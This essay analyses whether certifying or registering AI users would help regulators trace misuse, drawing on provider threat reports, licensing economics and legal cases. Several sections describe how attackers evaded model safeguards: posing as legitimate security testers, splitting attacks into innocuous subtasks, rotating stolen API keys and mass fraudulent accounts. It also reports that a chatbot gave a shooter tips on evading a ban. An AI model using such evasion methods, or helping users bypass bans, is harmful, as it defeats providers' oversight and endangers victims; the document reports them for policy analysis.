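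The court struck down a separate real-name rule for election campaigns in January 2021, according to ElectionJudgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*. But it has upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. A registry limited to the most dangerous AI tools would probably be easier to defend than one covering every chatbot user. It would also hold less data for someone to steal, especially if the issuer deleted its copy of each passport after checking it and kept only what it needed to prevent duplicate certificates and answer a court order.

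## Would a registry help regulators trace misuse?

A registry of certified users would help most after a provider had found a suspicious account, but would do little to help anyone find it. With the registry, investigators could get a name, look for the same person's accounts at other companies and stop that person from opening new ones.

### From a harm back to an account

Suppose someone steals a hospital's patient records, and the police want to know whether the attacker used an AI model. They start with what the attacker left behind, such as malicious code, a ransom note and the internet addresses in the hospital's logs. This evidence doesn't normally identify a model, let alone an account. The police need a clue that also appears in a provider's records, such as an internet address the attacker used for both the break-in and the model, or an API key left in the code.

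An email address can be enough to link an AI account to misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking campaigns that security companies had already written about. In at least one case, the address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI made the connection without a registry, though a registry might have added a name.

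The first clue to misuse sometimes comes from outside the AI company. OpenAI began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner with exposing a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project had also confirmed who was involved.

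Outsiders can see things that a provider can't. Anthropic may catch propaganda while someone is still writing it, but can't see what happens to it after publication. A social network sees the published posts but not the AI conversations that produced them. Anthropic also publishes some of the internet addresses that attackers used, so a hospital can search its own logs for them. A registry doesn't help with this kind of matching, because the police need a suspect or an account before they can find the hospital's attacker in a list of ten million names.

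### From suspicious activity forward to a person

Tracing can also start at the provider, where a filter flags some requests and an employee reviews the account's other activity. OpenAI finds that many requests from hackers and scammers, such as translating a text or modifying code, fall into a "gray zone" and could be innocent or harmful depending on the context. Its investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single messages.

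Investigators then look for related accounts by comparing internet addresses, working hours and instructions. They also search public sources. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), they found online activity that matched tactics a ChatGPT user had described.

Investigators can identify individual users without a registry. Anthropic traced one hacking operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates. It learned that one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. But many published investigations end with only a group, a nickname or a probable location.

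Providers can also check identities selectively. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, it can require account owners to verify their identity and ban those who fail. This gives it some of the benefits of a registry without collecting every user's passport. But a suspect can abandon the account without giving a name.

If every user had a verified identity, the provider would have each user's name from the start. It could also more easily tell whether two accounts belonged to the same person, even if that person had changed their email address, payment card and internet connection.

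### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known test case. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them.

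The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. This worked until mid-September, when the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but named no individuals.

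Certification would not have improved the detection, which depended on what the accounts did, but it might have made the cover story harder to use. If only certified testers could direct a model to attack a network, telling Claude "I work for a security firm" would not have worked without a matching credential. The group would have had to deceive an issuer or take over a certified account. A state can do either, but it takes longer than lying to the model.

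A registry might also have shortened the ten days by letting Anthropic look up every account held by the same person, unless the group used a different person for each account. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the names on file would probably have been false or borrowed. Even a real name would have been of limited use to American police, because China is unlikely to hand over its spies.

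### When the name on file is the wrong one

A registry could lead investigators to an innocent person. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. Anthropic found that the attacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. A registry lookup would have produced the owners' names. That could still help, but only if the police treated the owners as possible victims and asked them how their keys had leaked.

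Another group in Anthropic's report set up fake identity verification pages. Victims completed a genuine check through these pages, and the attackers then took over the verified session. The website relying on the check would have on record the real document and face of someone who knew nothing about the fraud.

Some people who work on influence operations don't know they are doing so. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a supposed research centre that Russian operatives appear to have run through an invented identity. It hired people in Latin America, who apparently did their research in good faith. If the centre had needed certified users, it could have had some of these employees complete the training.

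In the Cambodian scam network, OpenAI found conversations about workers' debts, fines and attempts to escape, which suggest that some of the scammers were human trafficking victims. Criminals who can force people to write romance scams can also make them log in under their own certificates.

The table summarises six cases from the companies' reports. The last column is a judgement about what a registry would have added.

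| Case | How it came to light | Whom the provider identified | What a registry might have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Sustained activity | A Chinese state-sponsored group | An obstacle to posing as testers |
| Hackers in Changsha | The provider's investigation | A group that included two students | Little; they were already identifiable |
| Hacktivist using stolen keys | The provider's investigation | One French speaker, not named | The names of the keys' owners |
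| Platform for virus researchers | A biology filter | The platform's operator and some of its customers' institutions | A harder return after the ban |
| Cambodian scam network | A lead from WhatsApp | A network probably based around Poipet | The names of workers, some possibly coerced |
| Central African radio station | An outside tip | A Russian-speaking media coordinator | Little; the tipsters had confirmed identities |

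A certificate required only for the most powerful models would have covered almost none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, the misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos classes. One researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on stronger ones blocked such work. To trace cases like these, a registry would have to include ordinary users of less powerful models.

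### Stopping a banned user from starting again

The platform for virus researchers is the clearest case for verifying users' identities. It provided covert access to American models for scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. If each person could hold only one credential, the operator would have needed to recruit or deceive somebody new after every ban.

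A registry would most hinder fraud that needs thousands of accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. One pool contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Finding 5,000 certified people willing to lend their names would be slower and more expensive than inventing 5,000 email addresses, and any of them might expose the scheme. Such operations also use stolen API keys, and a limit on accounts wouldn't prevent that.

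Proving who is behind such a campaign is difficult. OpenAI stopped a similar one that began in early July 2026 (OpenAI, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*). It linked parts of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). A registry could have supplied that evidence only if those people had registered under their real names.

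Some people also open new accounts after being banned. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the February 2026 mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding another account ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). Identity verification could have made it much harder to open a second account, though it's impossible to know whether that would have affected the attack.

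### Sharing bans between providers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that a single operation may use different models at different stages. Providers already exchange information about such operations, but informally. In 2025, OpenAI explained that it had used a published Anthropic report to connect a propaganda operation on Claude to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. If providers had shared their bans and verified users' identities, Anthropic might have been able to refuse that actor at sign-up, provided the same people had applied.

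Companies mostly share technical clues, such as internet addresses and domain names, which an attacker can replace in an afternoon. A verified identity is harder to replace, so sharing it would be more effective but also more dangerous for someone banned by mistake.

British banks and other companies have long shared records of suspected fraud through a non-profit called Cifas. Before adding someone, a member must have evidence strong enough to support a report to the police. Other members are supposed to make their own enquiries rather than refuse the person automatically. The record can last six years, and people who believe a bank listed them unfairly can complain to an ombudsman. Some people still find out they are on the list only when their bank closes their account.

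AI providers would need an equally strict rule because they ban people for very different reasons. Anthropic banned two researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries while they were redesigning toxins, largely for therapeutic purposes. Breaking one company's regional policy shouldn't cut someone off from every other model. A shared list could be limited to serious misuse, such as attacks on computer networks, and each entry could expire unless renewed.

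Even a perfect list of banned AI users would not shut down an operation on other platforms. After OpenAI banned the accounts of one Chinese propaganda network, part of the network kept posting on X. OpenAI later acknowledged that the news site Philstar.com had independently discovered it there.

### A good detector still flags mostly innocent people

The rarity of dangerous people causes the same problem for forward tracing as for screening applicants, and a registry can't solve it. Suppose there are 10 million certified users, of whom 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It flags 99 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so the share of flagged users who are malicious is

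$$\frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

If the provider reported everyone the detector flagged, the police would get about a hundred innocent names for every guilty one. Verified names make this mistake more serious, because the police can visit the wrong person's home.

A second check can help a lot. Let $N$ be the number of users and $M$ the number who are malicious. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the shares of malicious users that the two checks catch, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of innocent users they wrongly flag. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the malicious share of users flagged by both is

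$$\frac{s_1 s_2 M}{s_1 s_2 M + f_1 f_2 (N - M)}$$

Suppose an employee reviews every flagged account, recognises 90% of the malicious users and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones. About 89 malicious and 100 innocent users remain, so nearly half of the users on the final list are malicious. However, the employee also wrongly clears ten malicious users whom the detector had flagged.

The table compares this with other arrangements.

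| Arrangement | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, one check | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 million users, independent second check | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 million users, second check that wrongly confirms 20% of innocent users | 89 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 100,000 users, 1 of them malicious | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 100,000 users, 50 of them malicious | 50 | 100 | 33% |

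The third row shows what happens if the second check repeats many of the first one's mistakes. For example, a hospital's penetration tester might ask for code that breaks into networks. An automatic filter would flag the request, and so would an employee who reads only the conversation. A good second check therefore uses different evidence, such as a phone call to the hospital.

Shrinking the certified group makes flags much more reliable if malicious users are concentrated in the smaller group, as with screening. If their share stays at one in 100,000, 99% of flagged users are still innocent, although there are only about a hundred of them to investigate. In the last row, the other 50 malicious users remain outside the group, where the detector doesn't monitor them.

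A large provider could feasibly review 10,000 accounts. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 5,000 hours, or a month's work for just over 30 people. If the detector produced a new batch every month, the provider would need those reviewers permanently. It makes sense to review each account first and look up the user's name only if the account still seems suspicious.

Experts find mostly innocent activity even when they examine use that seems suspicious. For example, Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

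### Mandatory SIM-card registration

More than 150 countries require people to prove their identity before using a prepaid SIM card. The aim is much like that of an AI registry. If a kidnapper calls with a ransom demand, the police should be able to find the name registered to the phone number.

Mexico introduced such a register in 2009 and abandoned it within three years. According to the official assessment, as summarised by the mobile industry's trade association, the GSMA, the register hadn't helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted. Between 2009 and 2010, daily extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8%. Mexico was in the middle of a drug war, so the register probably didn't cause the rise, and crime might have risen even more without it. But according to the assessment, the planners also made a basic mistake by assuming that criminals would use phones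 registered in their own names.

The identity checks were also weak. Mexicans could register by text message, and some gave the name of the president, Felipe Calderón. In 2022, the Supreme Court struck down a second register, which would have collected fingerprints or other biometric data, before it began operating. In January 2026, Mexico started a third register, which links each phone number to an official identity.

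The Philippines had similar trouble after it made SIM card registration compulsory in 2022. The following year, investigators told the country's senate that they had registered SIM cards using a picture of a grinning monkey. Text message scams also continued.

The GSMA has found no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduces crime, but the effect of a rule is hard to measure when an entire country adopts it at once. The GSMA also has an interest in this finding because its members have to pay for the checks. British security and police experts had no such interest, and they also advised against compulsory registration in the 2000s. They thought it would bring no significant new benefits to investigations.

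An AI registry could avoid some of these failures. A face check against a passport chip would reject the monkey photo. A provider can also ask for a credential at every sign-in, whereas someone can use a registered SIM card for years without another check. Mexico's basic mistake would be harder to avoid, because certified accounts, like SIM cards, can pass from one person to another.

### Suspicious-activity reports from banks

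Banks already know their customers' names and must report suspicious behaviour. In the 2023 financial year, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury agency with roughly 300 employees. Investigators elsewhere can also search the reports.

In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. Their systems had produced about 16 million alerts in a year, from which the banks filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, 4% of reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. The banks spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people on this and related work. The European police agency Europol similarly estimated in 2017 that the authorities investigated about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports further.

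These figures understate how useful the reports are, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. The US tax agency's criminal investigators found that the main suspect appeared in a related bank filing in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024. That figure includes routine reports of large cash payments, and a suspect's appearance in a report doesn't prove that the report helped. Still, it suggests that the reports are more useful for looking up known suspects than for alerting investigators to new ones. An investigator can search for a suspect's name even if nobody paid attention to the report when it arrived.

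An AI registry would probably follow the same pattern. Reports about certified users would rarely start an investigation, but they could help police who already had a suspect's name. The archive would be useful only if it kept reports about many innocent people for years. It would also fill up quickly, because AI providers would have the same incentive to report too much as banks, which regulators punish for failing to report a criminal but seldom for reporting an honest customer.

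### What regulators would need besides a list

Tracing misuse first requires logs, which providers often delete after 30 days. The virus researchers' platform hid its requests from Anthropic by using a service that kept no content. Regulators could require longer retention for the riskiest tools, or only for flagged accounts, to limit how much private conversation providers had to store.

Providers would also need a clear duty to report. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the shooting but hadn't told the police, because it didn't see an imminent threat. Verifying the user's name more thoroughly would not have changed that decision. A law could specify when a provider must report, such as when an account contains a credible plan to kill someone. The threshold would have to be high, or the police would receive reports on the scale of the 4.6 million filed by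 banks.

To use the information it receives, a regulator needs staff who can tell an authorised penetration test from an attack, and those people can earn more at a security company. It also needs secure systems and a quick way to ask a provider for more information. Without these, the registry would hold a large amount of personal data that nobody uses.

Access across borders may be the most difficult requirement. Most frontier providers are American, but their users and the victims of misuse live all over the world. In 2013, a White House review group estimated that foreign requests for evidence under legal assistance treaties took about ten months on average. A log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted about nine months before the evidence was provided. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime partly solves this by letting one member ask another to have data preserved while it prepares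 a full request, but China and Russia aren't members.

Newer EU rules give authorities faster access to evidence. Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order certain online services to hand over evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, even if the service is based elsewhere. The rules cover communications and some data storage services, but may not cover every AI model. Faster access would not have helped with the Changsha students or the Russian spies in Anthropic's reports, because their governments would have had to cooperate.

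### Models that leave no trail

A registry would not help regulators trace misuse of a model that someone runs on their own computer, because no provider checks a login or stores the conversation. The site that distributed the model might have a record of the download, but that record could be one of hundreds of thousands, and people can share the files with others.

The attack still leaves traces at the hospital, and the police may find the model and its conversations if they seize the attacker's computer, but they must first identify the attacker by other means. If the attacker rented a server to run the model, the hosting company may know who paid, but it usually doesn't know what the customer asked the model to do.

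Serious operations already combine hosted and locally run models. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* describes an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that used locally run models. The user of a ChatGPT account linked to the Chinese authorities had also uploaded status reports on the work and asked for help editing them. OpenAI removed that account, but it would have had no such account to find if the user had edited the reports with a local model too.

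## What would it cost, and who would be shut out?

A certification scheme that prevented only some accidents and crimes could still be worth having if it cost little. The cost depends mostly on how many people need a certificate. Certifying only security specialists would be a small expense, but certifying everyone who uses a frontier model would take millions of years of working time in total.

### Hours and fees

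The AI driver's licence would take each applicant an estimated five to twelve hours. If a billion people needed one, the total would be 5 to 12 billion hours, or 2.5 to 6 million working years of 2,000 hours each. A billion users is plausible, since Anthropic alone had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If only 100,000 security specialists needed the licence, the total would be 250 to 600 working years.

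The table adds an invented middle case, in which 10 million people need a certificate to run AI agents. The last column assumes a one-hour practical exam with one examiner per candidate.

| Who needs a certificate | People | Study and testing, in working years | Examiners' time, in working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses a frontier model | 1 billion | 2.5 to 6 million | 500,000 |
| People who run agents | 10 million | 25,000 to 60,000 | 5,000 |
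| Security specialists | 100,000 | 250 to 600 | 50 |

Hiring half a million examiners is unrealistic, so a licence for everyone would need an exam that software can run and mark. Software can count the planted errors a candidate catches, but judging how well a penetration tester supervised an agent would be harder to automate, so a wider scheme would probably have a worse exam.

If the licence were permanent, users would spend these hours only once. If it expired after five years, as the CITI research certificate does, and holders had to repeat the whole course, they would each spend an average of 1 to 2.4 hours a year on it. Part of that time would be offset by the work their training saved them later.

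Fees could range from nothing, as with the recreational drone test, to hundreds of dollars. R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026) puts the fees for an average American job licence at almost $300. At that price, a billion users would pay about $300 billion in total, and 100,000 specialists about $30 million. A short online course should cost users much less, especially if a sponsor paid for it.

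Providers would also have to check certificates, and there is little evidence on what that would cost. *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026) suggests that complying with age-check laws could cost the online pornography industry tens of millions of dollars a year. That figure is a rough guess, and it is for a simpler check, since a website only has to establish a visitor's age, not whether they still hold a valid certificate.

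Whether the course is worth its cost to society depends on what a user could damage. Let $q$ be the chance that an untrained user causes a serious accident while the certificate is valid, $L$ the loss from such an accident, and $r$ the share of accidents that training prevents. Let $h$ be the hours the course takes, $w$ the value of an hour, and $F$ the cost of fees and checks. Counting only accidents, the course is worthwhile if

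$$q\,r\,L > hw + F$$

Suppose a tester spends ten hours on the course at $60 an hour and pays $300 in fees, or $900 in total. If an accident at the hospital would cost $1 million and training prevents a tenth of accidents, the course is worthwhile when the tester's chance of causing one is above 0.9%. For someone who uses a model to write letters, ten hours at $20 an hour plus $30 in fees comes to $230. If their worst likely mistake would cost $1,000, the course saves at most $100, even if they would be certain to make that mistake without it. These numbers are invented, but no plausible change to them would make the two cases similar.

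### What economists find about job licences

Occupational licensing is the best-studied comparison. About one in five American workers needs a government licence to do their job. Economists would call a compulsory certificate for AI users a licence, because they use "certification" for a weaker rule under which anyone may do the job but only qualified people may use the title.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. It estimates that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15% and reduces employment in it by 29%. Customers valued the work of licensed people more, but this made up for only 80% of the increase in price. Workers earned back only about 60% of what it cost them to qualify. Overall, licensing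 reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%.

Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, estimate that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17 to 27%. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that licensing makes people 24% less likely to enter an occupation. The main causes are fees and minimum age and education requirements.

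The evidence that licensing improves quality is weaker. Furman (2016) reported in *Prepared Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that most studies hadn't found that stricter requirements improve quality, safety or health, though researchers had examined only a handful of occupations. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a website where people hire home-improvement professionals. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but customers weren't more satisfied.

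Midwives are an important exception. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that American midwife licensing laws introduced between 1900 and 1940 reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8%. An untrained midwife could kill a patient, and patients had few ways to judge a midwife's skill beforehand. But requiring accountants to study for longer had no effect on how quickly they were promoted, according to a study listed in the Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*. The institute campaigns against licensing, though its list also includes the midwife study.

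### Which effects would carry over to AI

A short course would discourage far fewer people than these estimates suggest, but it could still turn away many casual users. The average job licence takes 362 days of education, according to R Street, while the AI driver's licence would take at most a day and a half and wouldn't require a degree. But people will put up with a year of training for a career, while someone who wants help with one letter may give up when they see a five-hour course.

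The effect on prices would probably also apply to people who use AI for clients. If only certified testers could use the strongest models, the hospital would have fewer testers to choose from and might have to pay more. Ordinary users don't sell their work with AI, so they would instead spend time studying or go without the models' help.

The 12% loss doesn't carry over to AI, because Kleiner and Soltas assume that a worker's mistakes harm only the customer. They acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong, as when a construction worker's carelessness injures a passer-by. With AI, the main reason for considering a licence is harm to other people, such as patients who didn't choose the tester or the model but are harmed when their hospital loses its records.

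Their main estimates also apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't. When they extend the analysis to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, licensing appears to be worth the cost. Directing an AI agent on a hospital's network seems closer to those occupations, while asking a chatbot for a recipe is more like waiting tables, which no state licenses.

Separate national AI certificates would also make it harder for users to work across borders. Blair and Chung cite research finding that licences valid in only one state reduced moves between states by 36%, while national licences had no such effect. This supports the single international standard planned for the AI driver's licence, under which a tester who works for hospitals in three countries wouldn't need three exams.

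Lighter rules also tend to become stricter. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found that states eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with full licences, and seldom repealed a licence. A voluntary AI certificate might likewise become a mandatory licence, and a five-hour course might grow into a much longer one.

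### Who would find it hardest to qualify

Independent researchers would have to pay for a certification exam themselves and study for it in unpaid time. If the scheme also required an employer's reference, many of them couldn't get a certificate at all. That would exclude some useful people, because outsiders often find flaws that a company's own staff have missed.

Paperwork would burden small firms most, because it takes about as long for a firm with one employee as for a firm with a thousand. If each firm had to spend 100 hours a year on records and security checks, that would take up 5% of a sole trader's working year, but only 0.005% of the working time of a firm with 1,000 employees. Large firms could also pay someone to keep track of changes in the rules.

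People without official documents would be excluded before they reached the exam. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Many of them don't use frontier models, but a scheme that required a passport chip would exclude far more people, including anyone with an identity card but no passport. An issuer could accept other evidence, such as a statement from a bank or a local official, though this would make it easier for impostors to get certified.

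A certificate wouldn't help users in a country that a provider distrusts. A security specialist at a Chinese hospital could get full marks and still be refused access to Claude. The American ban on foreign users in June 2026 would have overridden any certificate those users held. Furman told the Senate that job licences can stop immigrants from using training they received abroad. An international certificate might serve them better than those licences do.

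If the scheme checked criminal records, it could exclude a very large number of people. Up to one in three Americans has some kind of record, and many job licences are closed to people with records even if the offence is unrelated to the work. Furman recommended excluding people only for convictions that are recent, relevant and a threat to public safety. Under that rule, an old conviction for shoplifting wouldn't prevent someone from testing a hospital's network, but a recent one for extortion would.

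### How a certificate could widen access

Some capabilities are already unavailable to users without approval, so a certificate could give them access. For example, an individual who passes all of OpenAI's ordinary checks gets only Daybreak Blue, which barely helps with advanced security work. A freelance tester can't reach the higher tier through further study, because OpenAI rarely opens it to individuals.

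If providers accepted an independent certificate instead of requiring an employer, the freelancer could qualify. A tester in a country with few well-known security firms might benefit even more, since passing an exam is easier than building a reputation.

This works only if the certificate replaces some of the existing checks. A provider worried about lawsuits might require the certificate in addition to its current checks, and the freelancer would then gain nothing from passing the exam. A law could require providers to explain in writing why they refuse a certified applicant. It could also protect providers from some liability when a certified user deceives them, which would make them more willing to accept certified applicants.

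The same certificate would reduce access if people needed it for things they can already do. Millions of users ask about symptoms, contracts and homework without any approval. Requiring the certificate only for requests that models refuse by default would spare these users the course and still help the freelancer.

### Free speech and anonymity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government, so an AI company could choose to require users to have a certificate. A law that made every provider do so would face a court challenge, because it would restrict what people can read and ask.

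Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the Constitution protects AI output because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) notes that courts haven't settled the question. Thayer (2026) disagrees with Barthold in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*. He considers chatbots a kind of interactive service with much weaker protection, and thinks legislatures can require users to have accounts and prove their age.

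Much of the argument concerns *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes certain pornographic websites check that visitors are adults. The challengers wanted the court to apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Few laws survive that test. The court instead applied "intermediate scrutiny", which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The majority held that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification" for this material.

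An exam requirement for all chatbot users would have much less legal support than Texas's age checks, though supporters of certification could compare the two. Texas may check ages because it has the power to keep sexual material from children. No state has a similar power to keep ordinary information from adults who haven't taken a course. The digital rights group EFF thinks the decision upholding those checks was wrong, and stresses that the court's reasoning covers only certain sexual material.

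The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes two other cases that suggest which restrictions courts might allow. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors because the Court wouldn't extend the special rule for sexual material to violence. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a state licensing law for online auctioneers because the law regulated professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally.

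Requiring a certificate to direct an agent to attack a network looks more like the auctioneer's licence, because the agent acts on someone else's computers, while requiring one to ask how such attacks work looks more like a restriction on reading. Writing an exploit without running it falls between the two, and a court could treat it as either.

Loss of anonymity is a separate objection. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in the Texas case, warned that adults would hesitate to give a website their details when someone might hack or subpoena its records. RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) makes a similar point about the GUARD Act, the age-check bill, questioning whether someone in an abusive relationship would still turn to a chatbot for advice if they had to identify themselves first. Coleman (2026), testifying to Kentucky legislators for the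 free-speech group FIRE, cited an Arkansas ruling that blocked age checks on social media partly because they burdened anonymous speech. That ruling came two years before the Texas decision, so other courts may now be more willing to allow such checks.

An anonymous credential would address part of this objection, but would not help someone afraid to apply for the certificate. Exempting ordinary conversation from the scheme would protect that person better.

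### Officials who favour their allies

The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use secret access rules to help their friends. In its hypothetical example, the administration names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and denies that status to the Democratic National Committee. One party could then plan its campaign with a better model, and voters might never find out. It adds that a president could also hold back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a competitor his family had invested in.

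Both examples concern the release of models and early access to them. An exam would make favouritism harder, because officials can publish the questions afterwards and hide candidates' names from the markers. Screening would bring the danger back, because a critic of the government could pass the exam and still be refused a certificate for being "untrustworthy". Vague criteria would also make the scheme easier to challenge in American courts, which are particularly suspicious of licences for speech that officials can refuse at will.

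The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps be able to overrule the decision. A certification scheme for users could adopt the first two safeguards. The issuer would publish its criteria and the number of applicants it refuses, and anyone refused could appeal to a judge. Some reasons for refusal would have to stay secret, for example if they came from an intelligence agency, but a judge could see them in private.

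### Rules that suit large companies

Economists call one common alliance behind licensing laws "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that both supported limits on alcohol. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) explains that the Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers made more money when legal sales were restricted. With AI, people who fear misuse could end up allied with established security firms that want fewer competitors.

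Such alliances seem to have mattered in the past. Carollo and colleagues studied nine major occupations and found that the chance of a state regulating one rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of a professional association forming there. Occupations facing more competition from immigrants were also more likely to become regulated. But riskier occupations were regulated earlier and more often, so public safety was also a motive.

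Licensing can also limit how many people qualify without making the exam any harder. Between 1980 and 2025, the US population grew by 50%, but first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. An AI scheme could have the same effect if it offered too few exam dates. Sometimes the requirements themselves are hard to justify. When Furman testified, Michigan required three years of education and training for security guards, while most other states required 11 days or less.

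Large AI companies would lose customers if every user needed a certificate, so they would probably oppose the requirement or lobby for an easy exam. But if a law passed, they could afford the checks more easily than a new competitor. They might also press for a syllabus built around their own products, which would make it harder for users to switch.

The Brookings essay, written by a former regulator, describes how this happened in broadcasting. Radio and television licences came with conditions meant to encourage competition and a variety of voices, but the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop them. Licence holders used the political influence that came with their wealth to protect their interests.

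Lawmakers could make capture less likely by setting a fixed pass mark, not limiting the number of certificates, and keeping training companies and large providers from controlling the exam. They should also be wary of exempting existing professionals. Kleiner and Soltas note that workers who already have a job often support licensing, which places little burden on them if the new requirements apply only to newcomers. Exempting professionals who use AI agents would be a particular mistake, because a tester with twenty years' experience may never have supervised an agent.

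A review before the law passes may help too. Maine requires one for new occupational licences, and according to Furman, only one occupation had become licensed there in 15 years. The law could also include a "sunset" clause, which ends the scheme unless the legislature renews it. Thirty-two states had a sunset process in 2016, yet few licences have ever disappeared, so a clause that legislators renew out of habit would offer little protection.
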